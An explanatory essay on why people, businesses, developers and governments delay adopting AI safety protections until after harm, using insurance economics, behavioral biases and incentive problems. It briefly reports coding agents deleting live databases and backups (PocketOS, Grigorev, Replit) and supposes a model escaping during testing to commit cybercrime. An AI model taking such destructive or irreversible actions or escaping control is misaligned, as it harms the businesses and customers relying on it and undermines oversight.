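# Why demand for AI safety protections lags until after harm occurs

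## What demand for AI protection means, and how a lag arises

Demand for AI protection is the money, speed, convenience or capability that people, businesses, AI developers and governments will actually give up to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. A protection can be a setting in an app, a test before a product goes on sale, an insurance policy or a law. Demand often stays low until something goes wrong and then rises quickly. Demand for protection against natural hazards follows a similar pattern. In *The Ostrich Paradox*, Meyer and Kunreuther (2017) observed that people often buy insurance only after a disaster and cancel it a few years later if they have made no claim.

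A lag begins when a protection becomes worth its cost and ends when the people who could have it adopt it. Harm often occurs in between. Some protections cost more than they are worth, so people who go without them are neither late nor making a mistake.

### Who can demand protection

Consumers mostly encounter AI as a finished product, so the protections available to them are mostly settings. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes settings that let a parent link their account to a teenager's and limit what ChatGPT shows the teenager.

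Businesses often use AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps and may have access to a company's code, files and customer records. A limit on what an agent may delete is therefore a basic protection. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production (live) database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and appeared to have deleted the backups too. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway, which hosted the data, recovered it and then gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made by a program. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) attributes this change to the incident.

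Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and they can test a model before releasing it to the public. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the government invites developers to take part but does not require them to.

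A test protects people only if the developer acts on a bad result, and acting takes time. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to a new model after the company found that its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm, were not good enough for a model of that ability. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company gave up weeks of sales and use for the sake of protection. Amodei (2026) explained the reasoning behind such a choice in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the chance that someone misuses a model depends on which safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them.

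Governments can demand protection on the public's behalf by passing laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Large developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state's emergency office, Cal OES, says in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* that compulsion was needed because not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient, although the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A government is an unusual customer for protection because companies bear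 most of the cost of complying. The government itself gives up staff time and some goodwill in the industry, and it may slow the development of a technology it wants.

### Concern, demand and supply

Stated concern, meaning the worry people report in surveys, does not show that they want protection from AI and will pay for it. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 40% expected AI to harm society, while 49% used AI chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In another survey in June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

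People who fear for society can reasonably keep using chatbots, because one person giving them up makes society hardly any safer. They may still want rules that bind everyone. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall reported a Gallup survey in which 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. Because the question mentions this tradeoff, it comes closer to measuring demand than a question about worry alone, though respondents could say yes without actually giving anything up.

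Actual demand appears when a protection is available and people have to give something up to use it. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, has settings that make the agent ask permission before it acts. The settings are free, but programmers have to spend time reading and approving each request. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reported that some prefer to let the agent decide more for itself. The engineer in Nolan's title, Alexey Grigorev, let the agent both make and execute changes to a website, and it erased a database holding years of course data. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. He later wrote that by handing over the whole job he had removed the checks that should have prevented the loss.

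Demand for a protection is separate from its supply, which is whether anyone offers it, to whom and on what terms. Before the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer who deleted data through the company's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. A program that sent the same command through Railway's programming interface, which lets software give Railway instructions, deleted the data at once. Abdelwahab gives this account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's own blog. A single customer, however much they wanted it, could not have got an undo option added to the programming interface that week. The customer could have used an access key with narrower powers, though Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made it obvious which key to pick.

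More than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI losses from their policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. State regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests by April. A few specialist insurers do cover AI, but they cap coverage at $25 million to $50 million per customer. A business without AI cover may therefore have looked for it and failed to find enough.

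Take-up, the share of those who could have a protection who do have it, depends on both demand and supply, so an observer can't tell from low take-up alone which is lacking. Demand also affects supply, since companies tend to build what customers ask for. Replit, another maker of AI coding tools, introduced automatic separation of test and live databases after its agent deleted a customer's data in July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. One possible reason for the delay is that few customers had thought to ask for it.

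### Externalities, defaults, bundling and mandates

Four terms from economics and law recur in arguments about the lag. The first is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the person whose decision causes it. CSIS notes that AI vendors cap their liability in contracts, which can create an externality by leaving the remaining losses with the businesses that use the product and, through them, with consumers.

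A default is the setting that applies if the user does nothing, like the 48-hour delay Railway now applies to deletions. Bundling means including a protection in something people already buy. Meyer and Kunreuther suggest including flood cover in ordinary home insurance, with a refund for those who opt out, which would also make it a default. A mandate is a legal duty to have or provide a protection. Massachusetts introduced one for car insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually did the same.

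### A worked example

A hypothetical business runs an AI agent with access to its live data. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent causes a $2 million loss. The expected loss, the chance multiplied by the size, is $20,000 a year. A safeguard costs $40,000 once, lasts five years and prevents 80% of the expected loss, so it saves $16,000 a year on average.

Five years of savings come to $80,000, but money that arrives later is worth less than money in hand. At a discount rate of 5% a year, with each year's saving counted at the end of the year, the five savings together are worth about 4.33 times one of them:

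value = yearly chance × loss × share prevented × 4.33

With the figures above, that is 0.01 × $2,000,000 × 0.8 × 4.33, or about $69,300. The safeguard costs $40,000, so it is worth buying by a margin of about $29,300. This estimate is conservative for a small company, because it treats a $2 million loss as only a hundred times as bad as a $20,000 loss, and losing $2 million might close the business.

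Now suppose another company's agent wipes its database, the story is in the news for a week, and managers come to believe their own chance of such a loss is 10% a year. Their agent has not changed, and the true chance is still 1%. The value they place on the safeguard is proportional to the chance they believe in, so it now looks ten times as valuable.

| Yearly chance the managers believe in | Saving they expect per year | Value over five years | Value less the $40,000 cost |
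|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $8,000 | $34,600 | −$5,400 |
| 1% (the true chance) | $16,000 | $69,300 | $29,300 |
| 10% | $160,000 | $692,700 | $652,700 |

The lag is the move from the top row to the bottom one. Managers who put the chance at 0.5%, half its true value, turn the safeguard down, then rush to buy it after the news. Buying it breaks even at a believed chance of about 0.58% a year, so the error that keeps them unprotected need not be large. Experience rarely corrects this error, since about 95 in 100 such businesses would go five years without an incident even with no safeguard.

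Managers who believe the chance is 10%, as in the bottom row, would pay $200,000 for the same safeguard. At the true chance of 1%, they would lose about $130,700 by doing so. A rise in demand after a harm can therefore replace an underestimate of the risk with an overestimate. In practice the true chance is seldom known, and another company's accident may be good evidence that the old estimate was too low. The example fixes the true chance at 1% so that underestimates and overestimates can be told apart.

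### Four explanations

A business that knew these figures and would bear the whole loss would buy the safeguard before any incident. Real buyers and governments often do not, and there are four main explanations for this.

The first explanation is that people underestimate the chance of a rare harm, or judge a protection over too short a period to see most of its benefit. The second is that decision-makers may judge the risk correctly and still decline protection because much of the loss would fall on others. The third is that waiting can be sensible while the size of the risk is unknown and better safeguards may be on the way. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench a poor policy if they act early and leave society exposed if they act late. The fourth explanation is political. Governments have many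 competing priorities, and a visible disaster makes a protection a higher priority.

More than one of these explanations may hold in the same case. The managers in the example might underestimate the chance of harm and also expect their customers to absorb half the damage. Timing is weak evidence for any single explanation. The White House finished its voluntary tests weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies, which fits a political response to a shock. But the president had ordered the framework on 2 June with a deadline, as Stanciuc noted, so the completion date alone cannot show that the break-ins prompted it.

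Changes in demand after an incident are more informative about why demand lags. If demand were low only because the costs of harm fall on others, news of an accident elsewhere would not raise it, because the news would not change who pays. When demand does jump, either decision-makers have changed their beliefs about the risk or they now expect to pay more of the cost themselves, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

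Each explanation for the lag implies a different remedy. If people misjudge a risk, a better default may be enough, or showing them the same odds over a longer period. If a company knows the risk but expects others to bear it, a default will do little because the company can switch the protection off, so the remedy is to make it liable for the harm or mandate the protection. If evidence is lacking, incident reports and tests are more useful than an early mandate, which could force thousands of businesses to buy a safeguard that turns out not to work. If politics is the obstacle, drafting the measure in advance gives a legislature something sound to pass when it suddenly wants to act.

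## First explanation: people misjudge rare and delayed harms

The managers in the worked example rejected a worthwhile safeguard because they put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.5% when it was 1%. The economist Howard Kunreuther, the marketing scholar Robert Meyer and the psychologist Paul Slovic spent much of their careers studying errors of this kind. Their most persuasive cases are about people protecting their own homes. When Hurricane Harvey struck in 2017, only 17% of homeowners in the area it devastated had flood insurance, according to Kunreuther, Botzen and colleagues (2023), in *Insuring against catastrophic risks*. Uninsured homeowners bear much of the loss from a flood themselves, so costs that fall on others are unlikely to explain all of the low coverage. Price doesn't always explain it either, because people often fail to insure against rare, large losses even on favorable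 terms, as Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) observed in *Neglecting Disaster*. The reason may be how people think about the risk.

### Six biases

Meyer and Kunreuther trace most failures to prepare for disasters to six biases, which they illustrate with floods.

| Bias | What a homeowner at risk of flooding does |
|---|---|
| Myopia | Looks only a short way ahead, so the upfront cost outweighs the benefit |
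| Amnesia | Forgets past floods and lets the insurance lapse |
| Optimism | Underestimates the chance that a flood will reach the house |
| Inertia | Keeps things as they are, which usually means doing nothing |
| Simplification | Considers only a few of the relevant facts |
| Herding | Does what friends and neighbors do |

Some direct experimental evidence supports optimism as an explanation. Coats and Bajtelsmit found that optimistic participants were more likely to underinsure, even when insurance had the best expected payoff. Overconfidence, measured separately, had no significant effect on the decision to insure.

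A list this long can explain almost any decision after the fact. Herding, for example, can explain why insurance stays rare on a street where few people have it and why it stays common on a street where most do. The explanation would be more useful if it predicted when people will refuse protection, which requires a more exact account of how they handle small chances, long periods and their own experience.

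### The threshold of concern

The best-known account of how people handle small chances predicts the opposite of a lag. It comes from prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose between risky options rather than how they should. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed that people replace the chance of a loss with a "decision weight", using this formula:

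w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the true chance of the loss, w(p) is the weight a person gives it, and g controls how far the two differ. If g were 1, they would be equal. Tversky and Kahneman estimated g at 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance, the numerator is 0.01 to the power 0.69, or about 0.042, and the denominator is about 1.05. The weight is therefore about 0.04, so people treat a 1% chance roughly as if it were 4%.

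That figure is only a rough guide. It is based on the hypothetical choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, and Tversky and Kahneman described the fit as reasonably good only for chances between 5% and 95%. At 1%, the students' answers were uneven. The median student considered a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14 for certain, three and a half times the expected loss of $4. For a 1% chance of losing $200, the equivalent was $3, one and a half times the expected loss of $2.

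Still, both answers are above the expected loss, which makes it hard to explain why people go unprotected. If the managers in the worked example gave a 1% chance the weight of 4%, they would value the safeguard at about $275,000 instead of $69,300 and buy it. The exaggeration also grows as the chance shrinks, because the formula multiplies a chance of 1 in 1,000 by about eight and a chance of 1 in a million by about 72. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows that under the standard weighting functions, people would insure fully against any loss that was unlikely enough, even at a poor price and with an added fixed cost, whereas real people tend to ignore extremely unlikely events.

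The account therefore needs a step before weighting, in which a person decides whether the chance is worth thinking about at all. If it falls below their threshold of concern, they treat it as zero and will pay little or nothing for protection. Above the threshold, they overweight it and will pay more than the expected loss. Thresholds vary from person to person, so a group facing the same small risk should split into those who pay nothing and those who pay a lot.

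In an experiment reported in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had participants bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at chances ranging from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid zero and others bid far more than the expected loss of four cents. The same split appeared when the researchers raised the loss to $40 and kept the chance at 1%, and it lasted through 50 rounds. Participants could learn little from repetition at these odds, since there is about a 60% chance of seeing no loss in 50 rounds.

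The split persists when more money is at stake. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, by Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, reports an insurance experiment with large monetary stakes and very small chances of loss. Many participants would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts.

Whether people ignore a small risk depends partly on the period over which they consider it. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) cites a study in which researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years takes about 40,000 trips, so ignoring the risk on each one means ignoring about a 1% chance of dying in a car accident over that period.

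For this reason Meyer and Kunreuther suggest describing a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a severe hurricane as the chance of at least one such hurricane over 25 years. They put that chance at more than 1 in 4, which is slightly too high. The chance of having none in 25 years is 0.99 to the power 25, or 78%, which leaves 22%. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) studied this kind of reframing, in which people consider many years together instead of one at a time, in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*.

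Ignoring risks below some threshold of probability need not be a mistake. Kunreuther and Pauly explain the threshold as a response to the cost of finding out how likely a rare event is. In the worked example, the safeguard is worth $29,300 more than it costs. If the managers had to spend $35,000 on an audit to learn that the chance was 1%, they would end up worse off than if they had never checked. On this view, the solution is cheaper information, which an insurer or a regulator could supply to thousands of businesses at once. Sunstein argues that an individual may sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but a regulator should not ignore it when 200 million people face it.

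*Black Swan Protection* (Ozdemir and Morone, 2012), however, reports an insurance experiment in which most participants were risk averse, with "no specific threshold probability". The idea of a threshold fits the people who bid zero in the other experiments, but it probably does not describe everyone.

### Myopia

People can estimate the chance of harm correctly and still reject a good safeguard because they count too few years of benefit. In the worked example, the safeguard costs $40,000 and produces savings each year for five years. Managers who look only two years ahead count about $29,800 in savings, so they refuse it. If they looked three years ahead, they would count about $43,600 and buy it.

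Managers who know the figures and still turn the safeguard down are probably ignoring some of the later years, not just discounting them. If they counted all five years, they would turn it down only if they discounted the future at about 29% a year or more, and few businesses borrow at anything like that rate.

In 1998, Kunreuther, Onculer and Slovic looked for this pattern by asking people how much they would pay for protective measures that lasted for different lengths of time. Many people offered the same amount for five years of protection as for one, although five years should be worth much more. Myopia is one possible reason. Another is that people answered with what they thought such a product normally costs, without calculating its benefit over any period.

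A short planning horizon can also be correct. A tenant who will move out next year gains little from flood-proofing a building. A business that expects to replace its AI agent in two years should count only two years of benefit, unless the safeguard will also work with the new agent. Software changes quickly, so shortsightedness is harder to identify in a company choosing AI safeguards than in a family choosing storm shutters.

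Meyer and Kunreuther propose a loan that spreads the cost over the life of the protection. Borrowing $40,000 for five years at 5% would cost the managers about $9,200 a year, against an average saving of $16,000. Even managers who looked only one year ahead would then expect to save more than they paid. But the saving is an average, and in most years they would see only the loan payment. The remedy works better if an insurer cuts premiums for customers who install the safeguard, because the saving then appears in the current year's accounts.

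Timing may also help explain why the same people fear some rare events and neglect others. Epper and Fehr-Duda (2018), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, note that people are very averse to plane crashes but reluctant to buy hazard or life insurance. They argue that the difference depends on when the consequences arrive and when the uncertainty ends. For example, a passenger knows within hours whether the plane has landed safely, while a homeowner may wait decades for a flood.

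### Experience and near misses

The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study read the exact chance of each loss on a screen. Outside the laboratory, people seldom have that number and judge a risk mostly by what has happened to them. In 2004 Hertwig and colleagues reproduced this situation by letting people draw outcomes from two unlabeled gambles, as often as they liked, before choosing one to play for money. They gave rare outcomes too little weight, whereas people who read the odds give them too much. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

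Sampling alone explains part of why people misjudge rare harms. Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of striking each year, and a hundred people each live with it for 20 years. On average, about 82 of them never see it happen. If they judge only by experience, they conclude that it doesn't happen. The other 18 or so have seen it at least once in 20 years, so they put the yearly chance at 5% or more. The average estimate across the group is about right, but four in five people underestimate the risk and the rest overestimate it. Nobody has reasoned badly from what they saw, but most people will refuse protection until they see the harm happen.

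The same arithmetic applies to a programmer approving an AI agent's requests one by one. If 1 request in 10,000 would destroy something important, a programmer who has read 1,000 of them has about a 90% chance of never having seen a destructive one. By then, reading them seems like a waste of time. Engineers who let the agent decide more for itself may be responding to a thousand requests that really were harmless.

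People may also buy less protection when they face a risk repeatedly. *Dynamics in risk taking with a low-probability hazard* reports an experiment in which participants owned digital "properties", each worth $30, with either a 5% or a 15% yearly chance of disaster. They insured less often when they faced the same risk over many periods than when each decision stood alone. But they did not overreact to the most recent disasters, and they learned from past outcomes roughly as a statistician would. This is evidence against the idea that they insured less because they forgot past disasters.

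Giving people the odds may help only for a while. Chaudhry and colleagues note research in which people who had accurate figures for a disaster began to disregard them and rely on their own experience. A business that reads a warning when it installs an AI agent will probably give that warning less weight after a year without incidents.

A near miss, an event that could easily have ended in disaster but did not through luck, can make people less willing to protect themselves. In 2011 Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin reported two studies of decisions about hurricanes. People who were told that earlier storms had spared a property by chance were less willing to buy flood insurance than people who were not told this. The effect held for members of the public and for people with a specific interest in risk and disasters. In the second study, which varied the stated chance of damage, learning of a near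 miss also made people less willing to evacuate. Participants appeared to take good luck as a sign that the property could withstand a storm.

A near miss can also make people more cautious. PocketOS and Alexey Grigorev both recovered their data, but Railway still added a safeguard in response, and Grigorev faulted his own lack of checks. The near misses that lower caution are probably the ones that look like ordinary success, such as a dangerous command that happens to fail, because nobody has a reason to investigate them.

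### Fear and probability neglect

Probability thresholds, short planning horizons and years without a harm explain why people do little before one occurs, but not why the same people later pay too much for protection. Sunstein, a legal scholar, proposed that when a bad outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little weight to its probability. He called this probability neglect.

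His main evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee. They asked some participants what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, and asked others the same question about a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock.

| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

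When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the amount people would pay to avoid losing money rose eighteenfold, while the amount they would pay to avoid the shock less than doubled. At 1%, they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid losing money, although at 99% they considered losing money worse.

Sunstein then tried a question closer to public policy, asking 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read that the risk was 1 in a million and others that it was 1 in 100,000. Half of the groups read a plain description of the cancer and half read a gruesome one. With the plain description, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173%, from about $71 to $194. With the gruesome description, it raised the payment by 81%, from about $133 to $241. Sunstein had predicted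 a smaller increase with the gruesome description, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

A rerun at Harvard Law School, reported in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009), gave a clearer result. When the description was plain, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment from about $59 to $241. When it was gruesome, the payment rose only from about $212 to $250. This time the difference was statistically significant, though each group had only 13 to 20 students and the payments were hypothetical. When the same students later named the price at which they would accept an electric shock that day, the median was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance.

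People in these experiments might have had good reasons to value a shock and a fine differently. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, addressed this by matching the outcomes for each person. Forty students in Basel first said what they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as insomnia or memory loss. They then chose between drugs with different chances of side effects, and between gambles in which each side effect was replaced by the sum that the same student had named. Although the gambles were equivalent, students reversed their choices 46% of the time on average. They picked the option with the better expected value in 61% of choices about money and 49% of choices about side effects. Pachur and colleagues concluded that people more often compare only the outcomes and disregard the chances when the outcomes are emotional.

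Sunstein sometimes extends the term to people who treat a real risk as if it did not exist, but his experiments showed people a frightening outcome and measured their reaction. They show how people overreact once they are afraid, and they cannot explain why someone who has never pictured the harm does nothing about it. Explaining that indifference requires the threshold or a long run of uneventful experience.

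Together the two effects produce both the lag and the spike in demand after an incident. Beforehand, most managers treat a small chance of loss as zero, so the size of the possible loss makes no difference to them. After they read about a company that lost its database, they picture losing their own and give little weight to how unlikely that is. A manager who would have paid nothing for protection against a 1% risk may then pay almost as much as if the risk were 10%.

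News of an accident can also raise demand through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The managers in the worked example did this when they raised their estimate from 0.5% to 10%. This differs from probability neglect, in which people stop paying attention to the chance instead of overestimating it. Sunstein concedes that in practice it is often hard to tell which is at work. The difference matters when calming an overreaction, because accurate odds should help managers who have overestimated the chance but may do little for those who are ignoring it.

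### The laboratory objection

The main objection to this explanation is that people in laboratory experiments sometimes insure sensibly against rare losses. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) is partly responsible for the belief that they don't. It reported that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Laury, McInnes and Swarthout suspected that features of the earlier experiments had produced this result, and in 2009 they published a test with real stakes.

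Their participants earned money, nearly always $60, by answering a general knowledge quiz, then decided whether to insure it in 18 gambles, only one of which would count. The researchers varied the chance of a loss but kept the expected loss and the insurer's markup the same. For example, a 1% chance of losing $60 has the same expected loss as a 10% chance of losing $6. Participants bought more insurance when the loss was less likely and larger, as a risk-averse person should. The researchers concluded that if people underinsure against catastrophes in real life, something other than the low probability must be part of the reason.

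This is a serious problem for the simple claim that people can't cope with small chances, but less of one for the explanation as a whole, because the experiment removed most of the other obstacles. Participants knew the exact chance and the exact price. They had to decide, so they could not put the decision off or overlook it. The loss would come within the hour, so a tendency to think only about the near future made no difference, and they had no years of uneventful experience to reassure them. A homeowner in a flood zone, or a manager with a new AI agent, has none of these advantages. The experiment was also limited because losing $60 won in a quiz is very different from losing a house.

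Prospect theory may also predict poorly whether a particular business will buy a particular safeguard, even if its formula for decision weights describes an average student's choices between gambles well. In *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor measured the risk attitudes of 1,730 people and used the results in 17 common models of choice, including prospect theory. All the models predicted the same people's insurance decisions poorly, often worse than random guessing.

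Many people will pay generously for protection against an unlikely harm when someone shows them the risk and the price and asks them to decide, so a low probability does not by itself make people refuse it. They are more likely to go without when they have to notice the risk themselves, estimate it from an uneventful past and pay now for a benefit spread over many years. Low take-up of flood insurance fits this narrower explanation but doesn't prove it, because homeowners may also expect government aid or be unable to afford the premium.

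### Judging the risks of AI

There is little evidence that people misjudge AI risks in these particular ways. The experiments above used sums of money, side effects, arsenic, electric shocks and storms, and none measured what anyone would give up for protection against an AI system. Applying their results to AI is an inference from how people handle other hazards.

The chance of a flood is roughly known, but nobody can tell a business exactly how likely its agent is to delete a database, and this difference could affect demand for protection. Schade and colleagues compared exact chances with ambiguous ones and found that ambiguity reduced the share of people who would pay nothing and raised what the others would pay. Worry predicted those payments much better than people's own estimates of the chance did, and multiplying the ambiguous chance by 1,000 had almost no effect. On that evidence,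 vague AI risks should attract more demand for protection than a flood with known odds, at least among people already thinking about them. Kunreuther and Pauly's account suggests the opposite, because an unknown chance is expensive to investigate and many businesses will not bother. An experiment could test this by offering real users of coding agents a safeguard at a price, telling some of them an exact chance of data loss, giving others a wide range, and not mentioning the risk to a third group unless they raise it.

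## Second explanation: those who decide do not bear the harm

The managers in the worked example could know that the yearly chance of disaster is 1%, count all five years of benefit and still turn the safeguard down if they expect other people to absorb most of the damage. Suppose the business would bear 30% of the $2 million loss and its customers the rest. The safeguard is worth $69,300 to the business and its customers together, but the business gains only about $20,800 of that and would have to pay $40,000. It refuses whenever it bears less than about 58% of the loss.

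Refusing the safeguard is the right decision for the business, although it leaves the business and its customers $29,300 worse off combined. Teaching the managers the true odds would not change the decision. If they had believed the chance was 0.5%, correcting them would raise their estimate of the safeguard's value to the business from $10,400 to $20,800, which is still about half its price.

The customers have a reason to help pay for the safeguard, because it would save them about $48,500 and the business needs only another $19,200 to break even on it. One large customer might well offer the money. But if there are 10,000 customers, each gains less than $5, few will bother to negotiate, and none can easily check that the business installed the safeguard. People who have no dealings with the business can't bargain at all.

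Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, listed the pressures that lead companies to take too little care and checked each one against the frontier AI industry. He found the largest problems in rare, severe accidents that hurt outsiders, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes. When a product hurts customers, the developer loses sales, so it has a reason to take care even without lawsuits. Trout recommends compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, and he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI products. The company did not fund the research.

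### The asset cap on liability

A company cannot pay out more than it has. If a company with $1 billion in assets might cause $10 billion of harm, it risks only the $1 billion, and the victims bear the rest. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout cites strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental damage.

He had argued in earlier work that the asset cap was the main problem in AI, and was surprised to find little sign of it among the major developers. He tested for it using a liability of $20 billion, which he thought was about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A liability of that size could have bankrupted many startups, though OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors. These figures date from 2025, and the largest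 startups are much larger now, which strengthens his conclusion.

But $20 billion is a limit on what insurers will cover, and a catastrophe could cost far more. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). At that rate, $20 billion corresponds to 2,000 deaths, and the 1.3 million US deaths from Covid-19 correspond to $13 trillion. The table applies the same rate to two hypothetical companies.

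| Deaths | Value at $10 million each | Share a company with $20 billion could pay | Share a company with $500 billion could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.5 billion | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | $20 billion | 100% | 100% |
| 50,000 | $500 billion | 4% | 100% |
| 1.3 million | $13 trillion | 0.2% | 4% |

So the finding holds for a disaster that kills thousands of people, but even the richest developers could pay for only a small part of one that kills a million. Courts might award less than $10 million per death, in which case the developers' assets would cover more deaths. Courts might also blame the person who misused the model, and then the developer might pay nothing, however rich it was.

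Owners can also lose more than a company's current assets, because a bankrupt company forfeits its future profits. Trout draws here on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company that mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit may take more care than society needs, while one that mainly fears running out of money takes too little. He puts many AI startups in the second group, since they lose money and have to keep growing to keep their investors. He doubts that larger reserves would make much difference, and guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

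### Government rescue

A company may also take less care because it expects the government to pay for the harm. Economists call this charity hazard. It requires a disaster big enough to force the government to act and an industry that the government will not allow to fail. Trout thinks catastrophic AI risks meet the first condition and the AI industry increasingly meets the second, because administrations of both parties have treated AI as critical to national security and the economy.

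A government can also rescue a developer without bailing it out, by paying for emergency services or compensating victims so that the developer doesn't have to. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response, though Trout found little evidence that they avoided paying for it. He also points out that a government angry enough to crack down on an industry is less likely to bail it out. A developer that expects a crackdown therefore has some reason to be careful.

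### The race between developers

Competition can discourage protection even when every developer would prefer to be careful. Suppose two developers each have a new model with a dangerous flaw that takes six weeks to fix. If only one delays its release to fix the flaw, it loses $1 billion, $800 million of which goes to its rival. If both delay, each loses $200 million. Releasing a flawed model costs its developer an average of $500 million in lawsuits and lost trust, and does much more harm to the public.

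If its rival releases, a developer loses $500 million by releasing and $1 billion by delaying. If its rival delays, it gains a net $300 million by releasing and loses $200 million by delaying. Each developer therefore does better by releasing, whatever the other does. Both release and lose $500 million each, when they could have agreed to delay and lost $200 million each.

The race encourages some kinds of safety work. Chatbots that invent facts annoy customers, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. But preventing a catastrophe that may never happen wins few customers, and Trout argues that developers neglect this kind of work. He cites reports that they rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling future superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers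 wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey did not measure what developers spend, however, and his other evidence is a handful of cases from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 is evidence against his argument.

Rivals can also copy safety research. If a technique costs $100 million to develop and is worth $60 million to each of five developers, it is worth $300 million to the industry, but none of them will pay for it alone. Developers have still refined some safety techniques extensively, including training models on human ratings. That technique also makes chatbots more useful, so its developer gains something even after others copy it. The research most likely to go unfunded is expensive, exploratory and of little use in the current product.

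### An AI Three Mile Island

One AI developer's accident could damage the reputation of the whole industry. In 1979, a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to public and regulatory backlash against the entire US nuclear industry. A similar AI accident could put even careful developers out of business, and the careless developer that caused it would bear only part of the damage.

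US nuclear operators responded by policing one another. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports on them, and a mutual insurer that accepts only the Institute's members. Trout considers the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, AI's closest equivalent, but thinks it is still very far from playing the same role. Developers would have to trust their competitors with sensitive information and avoid breaking antitrust law.

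Even well-intentioned developers could release a dangerous model. If each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It results from honest mistakes, so making developers pay for the harm would help only if it made them check more carefully or consult one another. Trout also lists startup founders' overconfidence, which belongs with the first explanation, so his list is not evidence that incentives alone keep demand low.

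### Managers who leave before the harm

The people who run a company may face different incentives from the company. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1%, a manager who stays for two years has about a 98% chance of leaving before one happens, but the cost of a safeguard appears in this year's accounts. Trout cites sociological research in which managers often resisted spending on safety when it reduced profits, and a book by John Downer that partly blames short tenures and quarterly earnings reports.

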